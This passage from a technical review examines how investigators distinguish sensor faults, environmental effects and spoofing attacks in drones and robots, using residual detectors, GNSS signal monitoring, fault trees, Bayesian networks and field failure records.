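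They also assume that a fault and an attack never occur together. In their example, a fault of size f combined with an attack of size α scores 3.05|f| − 2.04|α|, whether the two act in the same direction or in opposite ones. The verdict changes to "attack" only once the attack is about one and a half times the size of the fault. Below that, a security team would hear that there was only a fault, which an attacker could exploit by waiting for a part to wear out.

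Other researchers have relaxed this assumption. *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020) reports a simulation with a covert attack from the start, an actuator fault after 5 seconds and a sensor fault after 10. The paper's method detected and isolated all three, but it requires the monitoring system to meet a particular mathematical condition. In the same paper, an earlier method signalled an attack when only an actuator was faulty.

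Roy and Dey's metric also has no class for environmental causes. A gust that pushed only on the first component of the state would produce the disturbance (1, 0), which scores −0.37 and counts as an attack. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025), a survey of drone security, warns of this kind of false alarm from sudden wind. Adding a third matrix for wind wouldn't help much in the two-component example, because some mixture of fault and attack can already reproduce any disturbance.

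The evidence comes from two simulations in which the observer had the correct A and B matrices. Nobody knows these matrices exactly for a real drone, whose behaviour changes with its load and battery. The negative result is more likely than the successes to hold on real hardware, because two causes that produce the same set of disturbances remain inseparable there, and noise can only make separation harder.

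### Discrimination by duration

Some causes differ in how long they last. A satellite receiver in a tunnel, for example, gives bad readings for a while and then recovers. Park, Ivanov and colleagues (2015), in *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults*, use this difference to avoid treating every bad reading as an attack. They describe each sensor by three numbers: how far a reading may be from the true value before it counts as faulty (ε), how many faulty readings are tolerable (e), and how many consecutive readings to count them over (w).

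The true value is unknown, so the method compares sensors in pairs. If two sensors disagree by more than the sum of their ε values, at least one must be wrong. If they disagree in this way more often than the sum of their e values allows, at least one has exceeded its limit, and the method raises an alarm. To identify the attacked sensor, the method needs a limit on how many sensors an attacker could have reached. With three sensors and at most one attacked, the attacked sensor is the one that persistently disagrees with both of the others.

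Park and colleagues tried this on the LandShark, a ground robot that measures its speed with a satellite receiver and a wheel encoder on each side. They drove it over grass, asphalt and snow, where the wheels sometimes slipped, and used those runs to set the three numbers. For a window of 50 readings, or five seconds, the receiver's ε was 0.19 metres a second and its e was 9. The left encoder's ε was 0.195 metres a second and its e was 11. The two sensors' readings could therefore differ by more than 0.385 metres a second up to 20 times in five seconds without an alarm.

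The researchers then added false readings to the data from 17 more runs. The table gives the percentage of tests that raised an alarm. The first column shows results for an older method that judges each set of readings separately.

| | Single readings | Window of 10 | Window of 50 | Window of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (false alarms) | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant error of 0.8 m/s | 62.7 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 |
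| Random error of up to 0.8 m/s | 4.9 | 36.1 | 93.3 | 100 |
| Stealthy attack | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Longer windows worked better against crude attacks but raised the alarm later. The method almost never detected the stealthy attack, in which the attacker could see the other sensors' readings and chose false ones to create as much uncertainty as possible.

A more basic difficulty for attribution is that the method separates brief problems from lasting ones, whatever their cause. Park and colleagues define an attacked sensor as one that exceeds its allowance for transient faults, and they state that this definition includes permanent faults. A worn receiver with a constant error would therefore count as attacked, while spoofing in short bursts would look like the transient faults caused by a tunnel.

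Ahmed and colleagues make a similar criticism, but they also suggest that duration could help distinguish faults from attacks, since faults tend to be abrupt and brief while an attacker stays long enough to do damage. That may be true of loose connections, but it isn't true of wear, and the fault that Roy and Dey simulated also developed slowly.

### Why slow drift defeats residual checks

Suppose an estimator corrects its position by a tenth of each residual, and a spoofer sends ten false fixes a second, each one centimetre further off than the last. The residual grows to ten centimetres and stays there, because each correction then equals the one-centimetre shift. After a minute the estimate is almost six metres out, but an alarm set to sound at a residual of half a metre would never sound. The estimator has followed the false signal, so its predictions are wrong by nearly the same amount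 as the measurements.

A detector that adds up residuals over time would do better, because ten centimetres in the same direction every time is unusual. But an attacker who knows the detector can allow for that too. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) studies "zero-alarm attacks", which keep both kinds of detector below their thresholds, and calculates how far they can still push the system. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, uses its lowest grade of intensity for errors that are either unobservable or indistinguishable from benign faults.

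Comparing a drone's motion with a separate model can give an earlier warning. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) simulated a drone running the PX4 autopilot and slowly increased the error in its motion sensors. The monitor predicted each next state from a simple model of the drone, averaged the prediction errors over a short window, and raised an alarm when the average rose 2.5 standard deviations above its normal level. The alarm came after about 12 seconds, compared with about 40 seconds for a check on residuals. With irregular delays in the control loop, the monitor raised its alarm after about 8 seconds.

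Nearly half a minute of extra warning doesn't help identify the cause of the drift, though it could save a drone. Ganiuly and colleagues call the drift an attack because they introduced it as one. A motion sensor warming up could drift in the same way, and the calculation would be the same.

An error that stayed just under the alarm threshold for several minutes is not, by itself, good evidence of an attack. *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) observes that an attacker generally wants to escape notice and a fault has no such aim. Such an error might therefore look deliberate. But faults that trip an alarm early often get dealt with before anything crashes, so the faults that investigators see after a crash will include many that happened to stay below the threshold.

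### Reflections, interference and spoofing

Radio measurements can distinguish between causes that produce the same position error, because they record the signal before the receiver converts it to a position. Receivers can remove some natural errors quite accurately, such as clock offsets and atmospheric delays, but errors from reflected and blocked signals vary too unpredictably to remove easily (*Robust Statistics vs. Machine Learning vs. Bayesian Inference*, 2025).

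Wesson and colleagues designed a detector that monitors both signal distortion and total received power, because a spoofer has difficulty keeping both normal. To capture a receiver reliably, the false signal has to be slightly stronger than the genuine one. If the two are similar in strength, they interfere and visibly distort the receiver's measurement of the signal. If the false signal is strong enough to drown out the genuine one, the distortion disappears but the total received power is suspiciously high. Reflections usually cause less distortion and no such rise in power.

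Wesson and colleagues tested the detector on 27 recordings. In recordings from city streets with many reflections, it wrongly reported spoofing or jamming (drowning out the satellite signals with noise) in 0.57% of tests. At ten tests a second, that is a false alarm about every 18 seconds for each satellite signal. They calculate that if the receiver raised an alarm only when the detector flagged six signals at once, it would give a false alarm once every two and a half years. This assumes that reflections affect each signal independently, which seems optimistic in a narrow street.

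The detector is better at establishing that somebody is transmitting than at establishing whether they are spoofing or jamming. It flagged every test during five spoofing attacks, but labelled 82% of those tests as jamming. In a sixth attack, the spoofer partly cancelled the genuine signal, and the detector reported no interference in 14% of tests and reflections in another 10%.

*GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (Kriezis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that cheap receivers can distinguish normal, jammed and spoofed conditions using received power and the strength of the satellite signals relative to noise. The paper validates the method on data from Jammertest, a Norwegian event that provides realistic interference under controlled conditions. Reflections are not one of the three classes, so the method alone would not establish the cause in the drone's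 case.

*Chasing Lightning* (Clements, Kriezis and Humphreys, 2026) investigated interference that briefly reduced satellite signal strength across Europe, Greenland and Canada. Data from 165 ground stations showed severe events on 75 days since 2019. Stations in Finland, Italy and Greenland lost signal strength in the same second, which rules out a fault in any one receiver. The affected area was also too large for the source to be a transmitter on the ground or in an aircraft.

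A burst of radio noise from the sun can affect an area that large. But a solar burst in November 2025 degraded all the satellite frequencies on the sunlit side of the Earth for hundreds of seconds, while these events lasted under ten seconds and stayed within a narrow range of frequencies. They also occurred mostly on working days and in working hours, which suggests human involvement.

For one event in June 2021, 201 satellites were above the horizon of every station that detected it, and signal strength could not narrow them down to one. Identifying a source took recordings of the raw radio signal, which receivers in Amsterdam and Trondheim both captured for 2.3 seconds during an event in February 2026. Clements and colleagues measured the difference in arrival time between the two cities 40 times over two seconds. Of the satellites above the horizon for all affected stations, only Cosmos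 2546, a Russian early-warning satellite, matched the measurements. A Starlink satellite also matched the timing, but it was over the Pacific, so the identification needed both timing and position.

Even this does not establish intent. Clements and colleagues use the qualifier "if deliberate", and two earlier cases of interference from navigation satellites apparently came from faulty or badly configured hardware. A confirmed transmission may also have been aimed at another target. *GPU-accelerated Direct Geolocation of GNSS Interference* (2025) describes civilian receivers near conflict zones as probably unintended victims of electronic warfare. An investigator could therefore prove that false signals brought down the delivery drone without showing that anyone meant to attack it.

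### Evidence that breaks a tie

When two causes fit the same measurements equally well, the investigator needs a measurement that one cause would affect and the other would not.

| Extra evidence | What it could settle about the drone | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent position sensor | whether the satellite fixes were wrong | why they were wrong |
| Radio records | reflections or spoofing, given a fairly clear view of the sky | weak spoofing among tall buildings; intent |
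| Network and command logs | whether somebody altered data or commands inside the drone | spoofing by radio |
| Other receivers nearby | whether the trouble was confined to one drone | reflections that affect only one spot |

Independent sensors help most when there are enough of them to outvote a bad one. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone on which any sensor might be under attack, but at most a certain number are. The software leaves out each possible group of suspect sensors in turn and checks whether the remaining readings fit the drone's motion. If they do, they give a "plausible state". If two position sensors disagree and either could be wrong, there may be two plausible positions, and the software chooses a command that is safe for both. A third position sensor would usually show which reading was wrong, but not whether that sensor was faulty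 or under attack. For the crashed drone, a camera would be most useful if separate software had processed its images.

Network logs can separate a fault from an attack when both act through the same channel. Ahmed and colleagues point out that if someone intercepts and changes a sensor's data on its way to the controller, the physical process may look just as it would after a fault, but the network traffic can reveal the interception. Similarly, if a drone recorded both the command the controller sent and the one the motor received, the two would differ if the command had been forged, but would match if a worn motor had failed to follow it. This works only if the attacker could not also alter the records.

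Data from other vehicles is a useful check because an attack on the drone, or a defect in it, is less likely to have affected them. If a second drone nearby had good position fixes at the same moment, a local cause such as a worn receiver or a reflection becomes more likely. If both drones had bad fixes, comparing the errors can help separate spoofing from reflections. Receivers that lock onto the same single spoofing transmitter all compute the same false position, wherever they are, whereas reflections cause different errors in receivers a few metres apart. The second drone should preferably be of another make, because two drones with the same software could share a bug.

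Most of this evidence exists only if somebody arranged before the flight to keep it. The raw recording in Amsterdam took up 60 million samples, or roughly 45 megabytes, every second, too much for a small drone to store for a whole journey. The two quantities Wesson and colleagues use, received power and signal distortion, take up far less space, and many receivers could measure them after a firmware update.

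## Fault trees and Bayesian networks

When investigators lack the measurement that would decide between the remaining explanations, they can still estimate which is most probable. The standard tools for this are fault trees and Bayesian networks, which combine an engineer's knowledge of how a system can fail with estimates of how often each cause occurs. Those estimates can come from maintenance records for worn parts, but they are mostly guesses for attacks, and the answer can depend heavily on those guesses.

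### Building a fault tree

A fault tree starts from one failure, the top event, and uses logic gates to break it down into basic events. The output of an OR gate occurs if any of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) traces the method to a 1961 study of a missile launch control system. NASA was slower to rely on it. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a calculation early in the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of a successful Moon mission, and the agency then avoided such numbers until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

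The main rule in building a fault tree is to trace causes back one step at a time, which Stamatelatos and colleagues call the "Think Small" rule. If device E receives no signal from device D, the immediate cause is that D sent nothing. An analyst who jumps straight to "D received no input" misses the possibility that D received its input and failed anyway. The analyst applies the rule to each new event and stops at events that need no further detail or about which there is no information.

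The handbook also suggests checking each component for three kinds of fault. A receiver might break under conditions it was designed for, break because conditions exceeded its design, or work properly on a wrong input, as a spoofed receiver does. Many analysts have accidentally left one of these out, according to the handbook.

A fault tree has no loops, but a drone's control system does, so the analyst has to cut the loop somewhere. For the delivery drone, a sensible place to cut it is at the first wrong position estimate. The analyst then uses the tree to trace how the estimate became wrong and treats everything afterwards as a consequence.

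Here is such a tree. All its probabilities are invented, and each applies to a single flight.

    Drone leaves its route and hits a building
      OR
        False fix accepted
          OR
            Receiver fault (0.0001)
            Misleading signal gets through
              AND
                Misleading signal at the antenna
                  OR
                    Reflections (0.005)
                    Spoofing (0.0001)
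                No cross-check (0.1)
        Miscalculation from good data
          AND
            Bug (0.01)
            Unusual manoeuvre (0.01)

The cross-check is software that compares satellite fixes with positions from the drone's camera and rejects any that disagree. It is unavailable on one flight in ten, perhaps because the street is too dark. It can't detect the receiver fault, because this drone's receiver also supplies the camera's clock. The bug is in an old version of the estimator that one drone in a hundred still runs, and it does harm only during an unusual manoeuvre.

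### Finding the minimal cut sets

A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the failure, but would not be if any event were removed. Jahanian describes MOCUS, a procedure that finds these sets from the top down. The analyst writes the top event in a table and keeps replacing each gate with its inputs. The inputs of an OR gate go on separate rows, while those of an AND gate stay together on one row. In the table below, semicolons separate the rows.

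| Step | Rows |
|---|---|
| 1 | false fix accepted; miscalculation |
| 2 | receiver fault; misleading signal gets through; bug + unusual manoeuvre |
| 3 | receiver fault; misleading signal at the antenna + no cross-check; bug + unusual manoeuvre |
| 4 | receiver fault; reflections + no cross-check; spoofing + no cross-check; bug + unusual manoeuvre |

Finally, the analyst deletes any row that contains every event in another row. If the table had included "receiver fault + no cross-check", the analyst would delete it, because a receiver fault is enough by itself.

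Even without numbers, the four remaining sets show that the receiver fault is the only single event that can bring the drone down. The missing cross-check appears in two of the sets, so a more reliable cross-check would protect against both reflections and spoofing.

### From cut sets to shares

If the events in a cut set are independent, the probability of the set is the product of their probabilities. For an OR gate, the exact rule is P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). When the events are rare, the last term is tiny, so analysts often add the probabilities of the cut sets, which slightly overstates the total.

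| Cut set | Probability | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver fault | 0.0001 | 14% |
| Bug and unusual manoeuvre | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 14% |
| Reflections and no cross-check | 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005 | 70% |
| Spoofing and no cross-check | 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001 | 1% |
| Total | 0.00071 | |

The total is about seven crashes in 10,000 flights, and the exact rule would lower it by only about 0.02%. Dividing each set's probability by the total gives the probability that the set was the cause, given a crash.

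One cut set often dominates. Jahanian analyses an industrial shutdown system with three sensors, a logic unit, a relay and two valves. The system has seven minimal cut sets, and one of them, the failure of both valves, accounts for about 95% of the total probability of failure.

For worn parts, the basic probabilities can be calculated from failure rates and test schedules. One of Jahanian's sensors fails unnoticed about once in 20 million hours, and technicians test it every four years. If it fails, it stays broken for two years on average before anyone finds out, so it is out of order about 0.09% of the time. The probability of spoofing can't be calculated this way, because attacks have no failure rate or test schedule.

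### Two updates and the effect of base rates

Suppose the drone's log shows that the cross-check was working. That rules out the two cut sets that require it to be absent, and the share for reflections falls from 70% to zero. The receiver fault and the bug remain, at 0.0001 each, so each now has a 50% share.

Suppose instead that the log contains nothing about the cross-check, but the flight passed close to a known source of interference. The investigator raises the probability of spoofing from 0.0001 to 0.05. The probability of its cut set becomes 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and its share rises from 1% to about 88%. The log is the same, so the rise comes entirely from the change in the base rate, meaning how often spoofing occurs on flights like this one.

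Bayes' theorem shows why the base rate matters so much here. For two competing causes, it can be written as:

    odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | spoofing) / P(evidence | reflections)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If spoofing and reflections leave the same position error, the ratio is 1, and the odds after reading the log are still 0.0001 to 0.005, or 1 to 50.

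Only very strong evidence can overcome a low base rate. The radio detector built by Wesson and colleagues flagged every test in five spoofing attacks but only 0.57% of tests among city reflections, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 175. One flag at the moment the drift began would raise the odds of spoofing from 1 to 50 to 3.5 to 1, leaving a 22% chance that reflections caused the drift. A flag at some other point in a long flight would be much weaker evidence, because false alarms are frequent.

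*Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (2026) proposes a method for finding stronger evidence inside the software. The method starts from the physical quantities named in an incident report and traces backwards through the program to whatever influenced them and forwards to whatever they affected. It then searches those paths for patterns typical of particular causes. A pattern that only an attack could plausibly leave would have a high likelihood ratio, so the base rate would matter much less.

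### What a Bayesian network adds

The shares above came from a fault tree and some arithmetic, but that approach soon becomes awkward. Jahanian notes that the original method had no way to include a success, such as a cross-check that worked, and that adding successes can disrupt the calculations. Bayesian networks handle both successes and failures.

In a Bayesian network, each node is a cause, a condition or an observation, and arrows run from causes to their effects. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. An analyst can convert any fault tree into a Bayesian network by making each basic event a node with no incoming arrows and each gate a node whose table contains only zeros and ones. The analyst can then replace those zeros and ones with values in between, for example if reflections without a cross-check bring the drone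 down only some of the time.

Networks can also deal with uncertain observations. Suppose the log entry "cross-check working" is just a status flag. It always appears when the cross-check works, but it also appears in a fifth of the flights where the cross-check has failed, because the camera is running but the picture is black. The weight of reflections then falls to a fifth of its previous value, to 0.0001. The receiver fault and the bug each keep 92% of their weight, because the flag would appear on 92% of all flights. Reflections are again the most likely cause, by a narrow margin, at 35%.

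Dependence between events is a third reason to use a network. Multiplying 0.005 by 0.1 in the tree assumes that reflections and a failed cross-check are independent. But a narrow street between tall buildings makes both more likely, because it reflects signals and keeps out light. If the cross-check fails on 40% of the flights with bad reflections, that cut set has a probability of 0.002 and a share of about 90%. Stamatelatos and colleagues allow for this in a fault tree by defining the second input of an AND gate as "B given the occurrence of A". In a network, the analyst would add a node for the street, with arrows to both events.

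| Invented case | Receiver fault | Bug | Reflections | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash only | 14% | 14% | 70% | 1% |
| Cross-check certainly worked | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Unreliable flag shows that it worked | 32% | 32% | 35% | under 1% |
| Cross-check fails more often with reflections | 5% | 5% | 90% | under 1% |
| Flight near known interference | 2% | 2% | 9% | 88% |

*Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) identifies the need for a fault model as the drawback of methods like this. Someone has to decide in advance which faults exist and how each would appear in the data.

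### Attack or accident at a floodgate

The fullest attempt to apply a Bayesian network to this question comes from Dutch water management. In *Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures* (2021), Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues considered a floodgate whose sensor reports the wrong water level. Closing the gate at the wrong time delays cargo ships, and opening it at the wrong time can cause a flood.

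The network has three layers. The middle layer is a single node for the cause of the wrong readings, with two states, attack and technical failure. The top layer contains eight contributory factors that existed beforehand. Five make an attack more likely: easy physical access, easy network access, no data integrity check, software in the sensor, and no updates to that software. Three make a technical failure more likely: poor maintenance, no shielding against electromagnetic interference, and an exposed location. The bottom layer contains nine test results that an operator can collect afterwards, such as whether a second sensor is also wrong or whether cleaning the sensor fixes the problem.

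Records of attacks and reports of technical failures were scarce and confidential, so the researchers relied on experts. Fourteen people helped identify the factors and tests, and a group of five then reviewed the structure and changed nothing. Ten experts supplied probabilities, which the researchers averaged with equal weights. Four of the ten gave no usable answer to at least one question.

Eight yes-or-no factors have 256 combinations, far too many to ask anyone about. The researchers therefore used a DeMorgan model, which needs only nine numbers, one for each factor and one for everything not listed:

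    P(attack) = [1 − (1 − v_L) × Π(1 − v_i)] × Π(1 − d_j)

Here v_i is the probability that the cause is an attack when only factor i is present, and d_j is the probability that factor j, by itself, rules an attack out. The "leak" v_L covers attacks that none of the listed factors would explain. The products include only the factors that are present. In *Probability elicitation for Bayesian networks to distinguish between intentional attacks* (2023), Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues say they chose this model because it can combine factors that make an attack more likely with factors that make it less likely.

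In the published part of the resulting table, the probability of an attack is 0.97 when all five attack factors are present and the other three factors are absent. Poor maintenance or an exposed location alone lowers it to 0.24, and missing shielding alone lowers it to 0.38. The formula multiplies the probability by about 0.25 for each of the first two and 0.39 for the third, so with all three present it is 0.97 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.39, or about 0.02.

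Some of these numbers are hard to accept. The 0.97 applies before the operator has run any tests, yet the experts reported few or no attacks on their own installations, where technical failures do occur. Accidental failures would presumably still account for more than 3% of the problems with a well-maintained, easily reached sensor. Software in the sensor also counts only as a sign of attack, even though the paper's opening example of a technical failure is a software bug in an alarm system that contributed to a large North American blackout.

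Chockalingam and colleagues then tested the network on two invented scenarios. In the first, the sensor was hard to reach, badly maintained and prone to fouling, its cable had deteriorated, and it worked again after cleaning. The network rated technical failure as the more likely cause. In the second, the sensor was well maintained but easy to reach, and a second sensor was also wrong. The network rated an attack as more likely. The evidence in each scenario points mostly one way, so the results show that the network calculates as intended, but not that it would be right about a difficult case. A wrong second sensor is also weaker evidence of an attack if both sensors are the same model and share a defect.

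No real floodgate or realistic test installation was available, so the probabilities remain unvalidated. Chockalingam and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how much confidence an operator should have in the result. They also say the probabilities apply only to one type of floodgate in one country at one level of threat. The structure could be a starting point for other systems, including a drone, but other experts would have to supply the probabilities.

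### Trees and networks for robots

Robots produce plenty of logs, which can be used to build fault trees. Cho, Byun and Lee (2025), in *Real-Time Health Monitoring for a Mobile Robot*, extracted abnormal events from a ground rover's logs, built fault trees from those events by hand and converted the trees into Bayesian networks. Failure of the magnetometer, which serves as a compass, contributed most to the probability of mission failure.

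An operator can use that result to decide which part to improve first. It is less useful for attribution, because "magnetometer failure" identifies where the fault appeared but not what caused it. A steel structure near the rover could disturb a healthy magnetometer, and the log might look much the same.

Models are also hard to keep up to date. Kohl, Muck and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic System Model Generation for Online Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, argue that models fixed in advance cannot keep up with robots whose software changes constantly. They propose mapping the running programs and the messages between them while the robot operates. The proposal is still a concept, and the map would supply a model's structure but not its base rates.

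A robot that is still running can also look for the evidence it needs. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a space robot that navigates by camera. The robot keeps a probability for each possible fault, predicts what its reliability tests would show under each one, and turns to the angle that should best distinguish them. In that test, it correctly told sensor damage from a moving scene and from degraded perception. A wrecked drone can't do this, but its operator could fly another drone of the same type down the same street.

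### Adding attackers to the tree

The basic events in an attack-fault tree are accidental failures and steps taken by an attacker. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) presents software that generates such trees for a quadcopter. A safety expert draws the fault tree by hand and marks the events that an attacker could also cause. The software then finds which programs are running, looks up their known vulnerabilities and attaches the matching attacks. In one test, a hand-drawn tree with 33 nodes grew to 1,845.

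The attack rates come from a public score that estimates how likely someone is to exploit a given vulnerability. The software converts the score into a constant rate, as if attacks occurred at random like rotor failures. For example, a score of 10% over 30 days becomes one successful attack about every 285 days on average. But a vulnerability that criminals often exploit in office computers may never interest anyone who wants to crash a drone, and the reverse is also possible.

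Pekaric and colleagues write that earlier work offers no consensus on how to combine random failures with deliberate attacks, and they advise using the results only to compare versions of the same system. One of the seven experts who assessed the software was sceptical of the calculated figures because many successful attacks go unrecorded. A survey cited in *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) found no model that precisely represents how safety and security interact.

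### Attackers who choose their moment

Even a correct attack rate would not be enough, because attacks aren't independent of other events. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg gives a small example in *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024). A system has two components, and disabling either one shuts it down. Each component has a 50% chance of an accidental failure, and an attacker can disable it only if it has failed, at a cost of 10. Suppose the attacker can afford only one attack. If they must choose a target before seeing which components have failed, they succeed 50% of the time. If they can see the failures first, they can target a failed component and succeed 75% of the time.

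The delivery drone's fault tree has the same weakness. It multiplies the probability of spoofing by 0.1 because the cross-check is down on one flight in ten. But a spoofer who could tell when the cross-check was down, perhaps just by waiting for dark, would attack only then. If such a spoofer attacked as often as before, the cut set's probability would be 0.0001 instead of 0.00001, and spoofing's share would rise from 1% to about 12%.

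The floodgate network has a related problem, because an attacker could target a badly maintained sensor and the network would then treat the poor maintenance as evidence of an accident.

Brown and Cox (2011) raise a more general objection in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. They argue that the probability of an attack depends on what the attacker knows, which the defender usually can't find out. In their example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. An attacker who can learn nothing more always chooses B. An attacker who can find out beforehand whether B will work chooses A whenever B would fail, which is 40% of the time. The defender has the same information about the plans in both cases, so even careful analysis of that information can't determine how likely the attacker is to choose each plan.

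They add that publishing an estimate can make it wrong, because an attacker may avoid whatever the defender ranks as most likely. This matters less after a crash, since the attack, if there was one, is already over. But an attacker who knew in advance how investigators weigh the evidence could still arrange it to look like an accident.

### Causes missing from the tree

The shares in the drone example add up to 100% because the calculation divides by the total of the four listed cut sets. Any cause the analyst did not think of gets no probability, however strong the evidence for it. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that the faults in a tree "are not exhaustive" and include only those the analyst considers realistic. The leak in the floodgate network partly fixes this, but it covers only unlisted routes to an attack, and an expert still has to guess its size.

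Fleet records offer a rough check for missing causes. The drone tree predicts about seven crashes in 10,000 flights. If the records showed twelve, and the other estimates were sound, about five would be unexplained. Adding an "other" branch of that size would reduce the share of crashes attributed to reflections from 70% to about 42%. The check is weak for rare causes, because a single spoofing incident would hardly change the count.

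### Ranges instead of single numbers

The calculations can still be useful. Brown and Cox themselves recommend working with a set of possible probabilities and choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. For attribution, this means varying each doubtful number and checking which conclusions stay the same.

In the drone tree, spoofing becomes more likely than all the other causes together once its probability passes 0.007, or about one flight in 140. An investigator can use that threshold without knowing the exact rate. A rate that high is implausible over a quiet city but quite plausible near a conflict zone. Two investigators who disagree can then argue about whether spoofing was that common where the drone flew.

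The tie between the receiver fault and the bug is much more sensitive to the estimates. As the proportion of drones with the old software goes from 0.1% to 10%, the probability of the bug goes from 9% to 91%. Here the calculation is mainly useful for deciding what to check next, which is the crashed drone's software version. If it had the old version, the bug becomes about 99% likely, and if it had the new one, only the receiver fault is left.

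Other conclusions hold over a wide range of spoofing probabilities. If nothing is known about the cross-check, and the probability of spoofing is anywhere from 0.00001 to 0.05, spoofing's share of crashes ranges from almost nothing to 88%. But across that range, reflections and spoofing together account for at least 71% of crashes, and both cause a crash only when the cross-check is out of action. The operator could therefore justify a more reliable cross-check without knowing whether anyone had attacked the drone, although the police would still need to know.

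## What failure records from deployed robots and vehicles show

The base rates in a fault tree or a Bayesian network should come from records of real failures. Researchers have compiled such records for rescue robots, an underwater vehicle, driverless cars and robot software. The most common cause differs between records, and attacks are almost absent from all of them. Both results depend heavily on how people collected the data.

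### Ground robots and robot competitions

In *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (2003), Carlson and Murphy followed 13 robots of seven models over two years. A robot ran for 8 hours on average between failures and was available less than half the time. If they calculated availability in the usual way, as running time divided by running time plus repair time, the average repair took longer than 8 hours. Among field robots, 42% of failures came from the robot platform itself and 29% from the control system. These figures are more than twenty years old, but people still cite them because few others existed.

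*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle (UGV). One study covered a short period during the rescue work at the World Trade Center, and another covered regular use of 13 robots over two years. The other eight were field tests by an evaluation office at Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base. The average time between failures was 6 to 20 hours. Carlson gives the same range in her thesis and says that it depends on the criteria for what counts as a failure.

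Effectors and the control system were the most common sources of physical failures, but studies differed on which was more common. Effectors caused 50% of failures in one study, while 54% occurred in the control system in another. An engineer would get very different base rates for effector failures from these two studies, but both could be right, since a robot that climbs over rubble wears out its tracks faster than one that drives along a road.

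Many of these robots also had a human driver who watched a video feed over a radio link. Short wireless range and too little bandwidth for video were common causes of failure, and a robot that steers itself would depend less on range and bandwidth. Among human failures, Carlson found that slips, in which someone intends the right action but carries it out wrongly, were more common than mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong. That result may not hold for a machine that people rarely steer.

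Gerald Steinbauer published a survey in 2013 that asked teams in RoboCup, an international robot competition best known for its football matches, about the faults in their robots and how much those faults mattered. A survey can cover many kinds of robot with little effort, but it depends on what people remember. A team will probably remember a fault that lost it a match better than one that disappeared after a restart.

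### 445 dives by one underwater vehicle

The record for Sentry, the deep-sea vehicle, is larger and more recent. After each dive, the crew writes a report that includes a paragraph on the dive's goals, what the vehicle did and why the dive ended. Thierauf and Scheutz used the reports for dives 300 to 750, which cover about 5,400 hours of operation and over 12,000 kilometres. They give outcomes for 445 dives.

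| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No issues before, during or after the dive | 253 | 56.9% |
| Departure from the plan, but mission completed | 168 | 37.8% |
| Mission aborted during the dive | 24 | 5.4% |

Thierauf and Scheutz count any departure from the plan as a failure event, and by that definition 192 dives (43.1%) had at least one. This includes cases where the crew changed the plan before launch because of bad weather, or ran out of time because of outside planning constraints. The rate is one eighth as high if only aborted missions are counted.

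The choice of definition also changes the time between failures. Dividing 5,400 hours of operation by 192 gives one dive with a failure event every 28 hours, while dividing by 24 gives one aborted dive every 225 hours. The first figure somewhat overstates Sentry's reliability, because a dive with several failure events counts only once. Sentry was probably more reliable than the early ground robots, but its two figures differ by more than the whole range that Carlson and Murphy reported.

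Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the reports. They fully agreed on 264 of 387 classifications, or 68%, and Thierauf and Scheutz settled the other 123 by hand. Whenever the models disagreed about an outcome, GPT-4o had labeled it a failure and Claude had labeled it a mission that succeeded despite a problem. Thierauf and Scheutz thought Claude had made the better inference, but they counted those dives as failure events to fit their definition. They reviewed only the disagreements, so any mistake that both models made would have stayed in the data.

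Thierauf and Scheutz do not publish the shares of failures due to hardware, software, the environment and people, which would be the most useful numbers for attribution. Their text refers to a table for the distribution of causes, but the table contains only the outcomes above. They say that mechanical and electrical failures were the most common and that no category accounted for a majority. With four categories, the largest must have at least a quarter of the cases, so hardware's share was between 25% and 50%, a wide range for a base rate.

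Even exact shares for each cause would reflect what the crew believed when they wrote the reports. A language model given the words "the sensor flooded" can only reproduce the crew's diagnosis. Thierauf and Scheutz admit that finding causes from written records alone is hard. It is hardest for intermittent failures, which made up most of the total, because a program that crashes and restarts by itself may leave the crew little to examine.

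### Collections of software bugs

Researchers build bug collections by searching a project's public history for changes that fixed something, then working out what was wrong. These collections give better evidence about the cause than a dive report does, because the corrected code shows what the developers changed. But they cover only faults that somebody found, reported and fixed in software.

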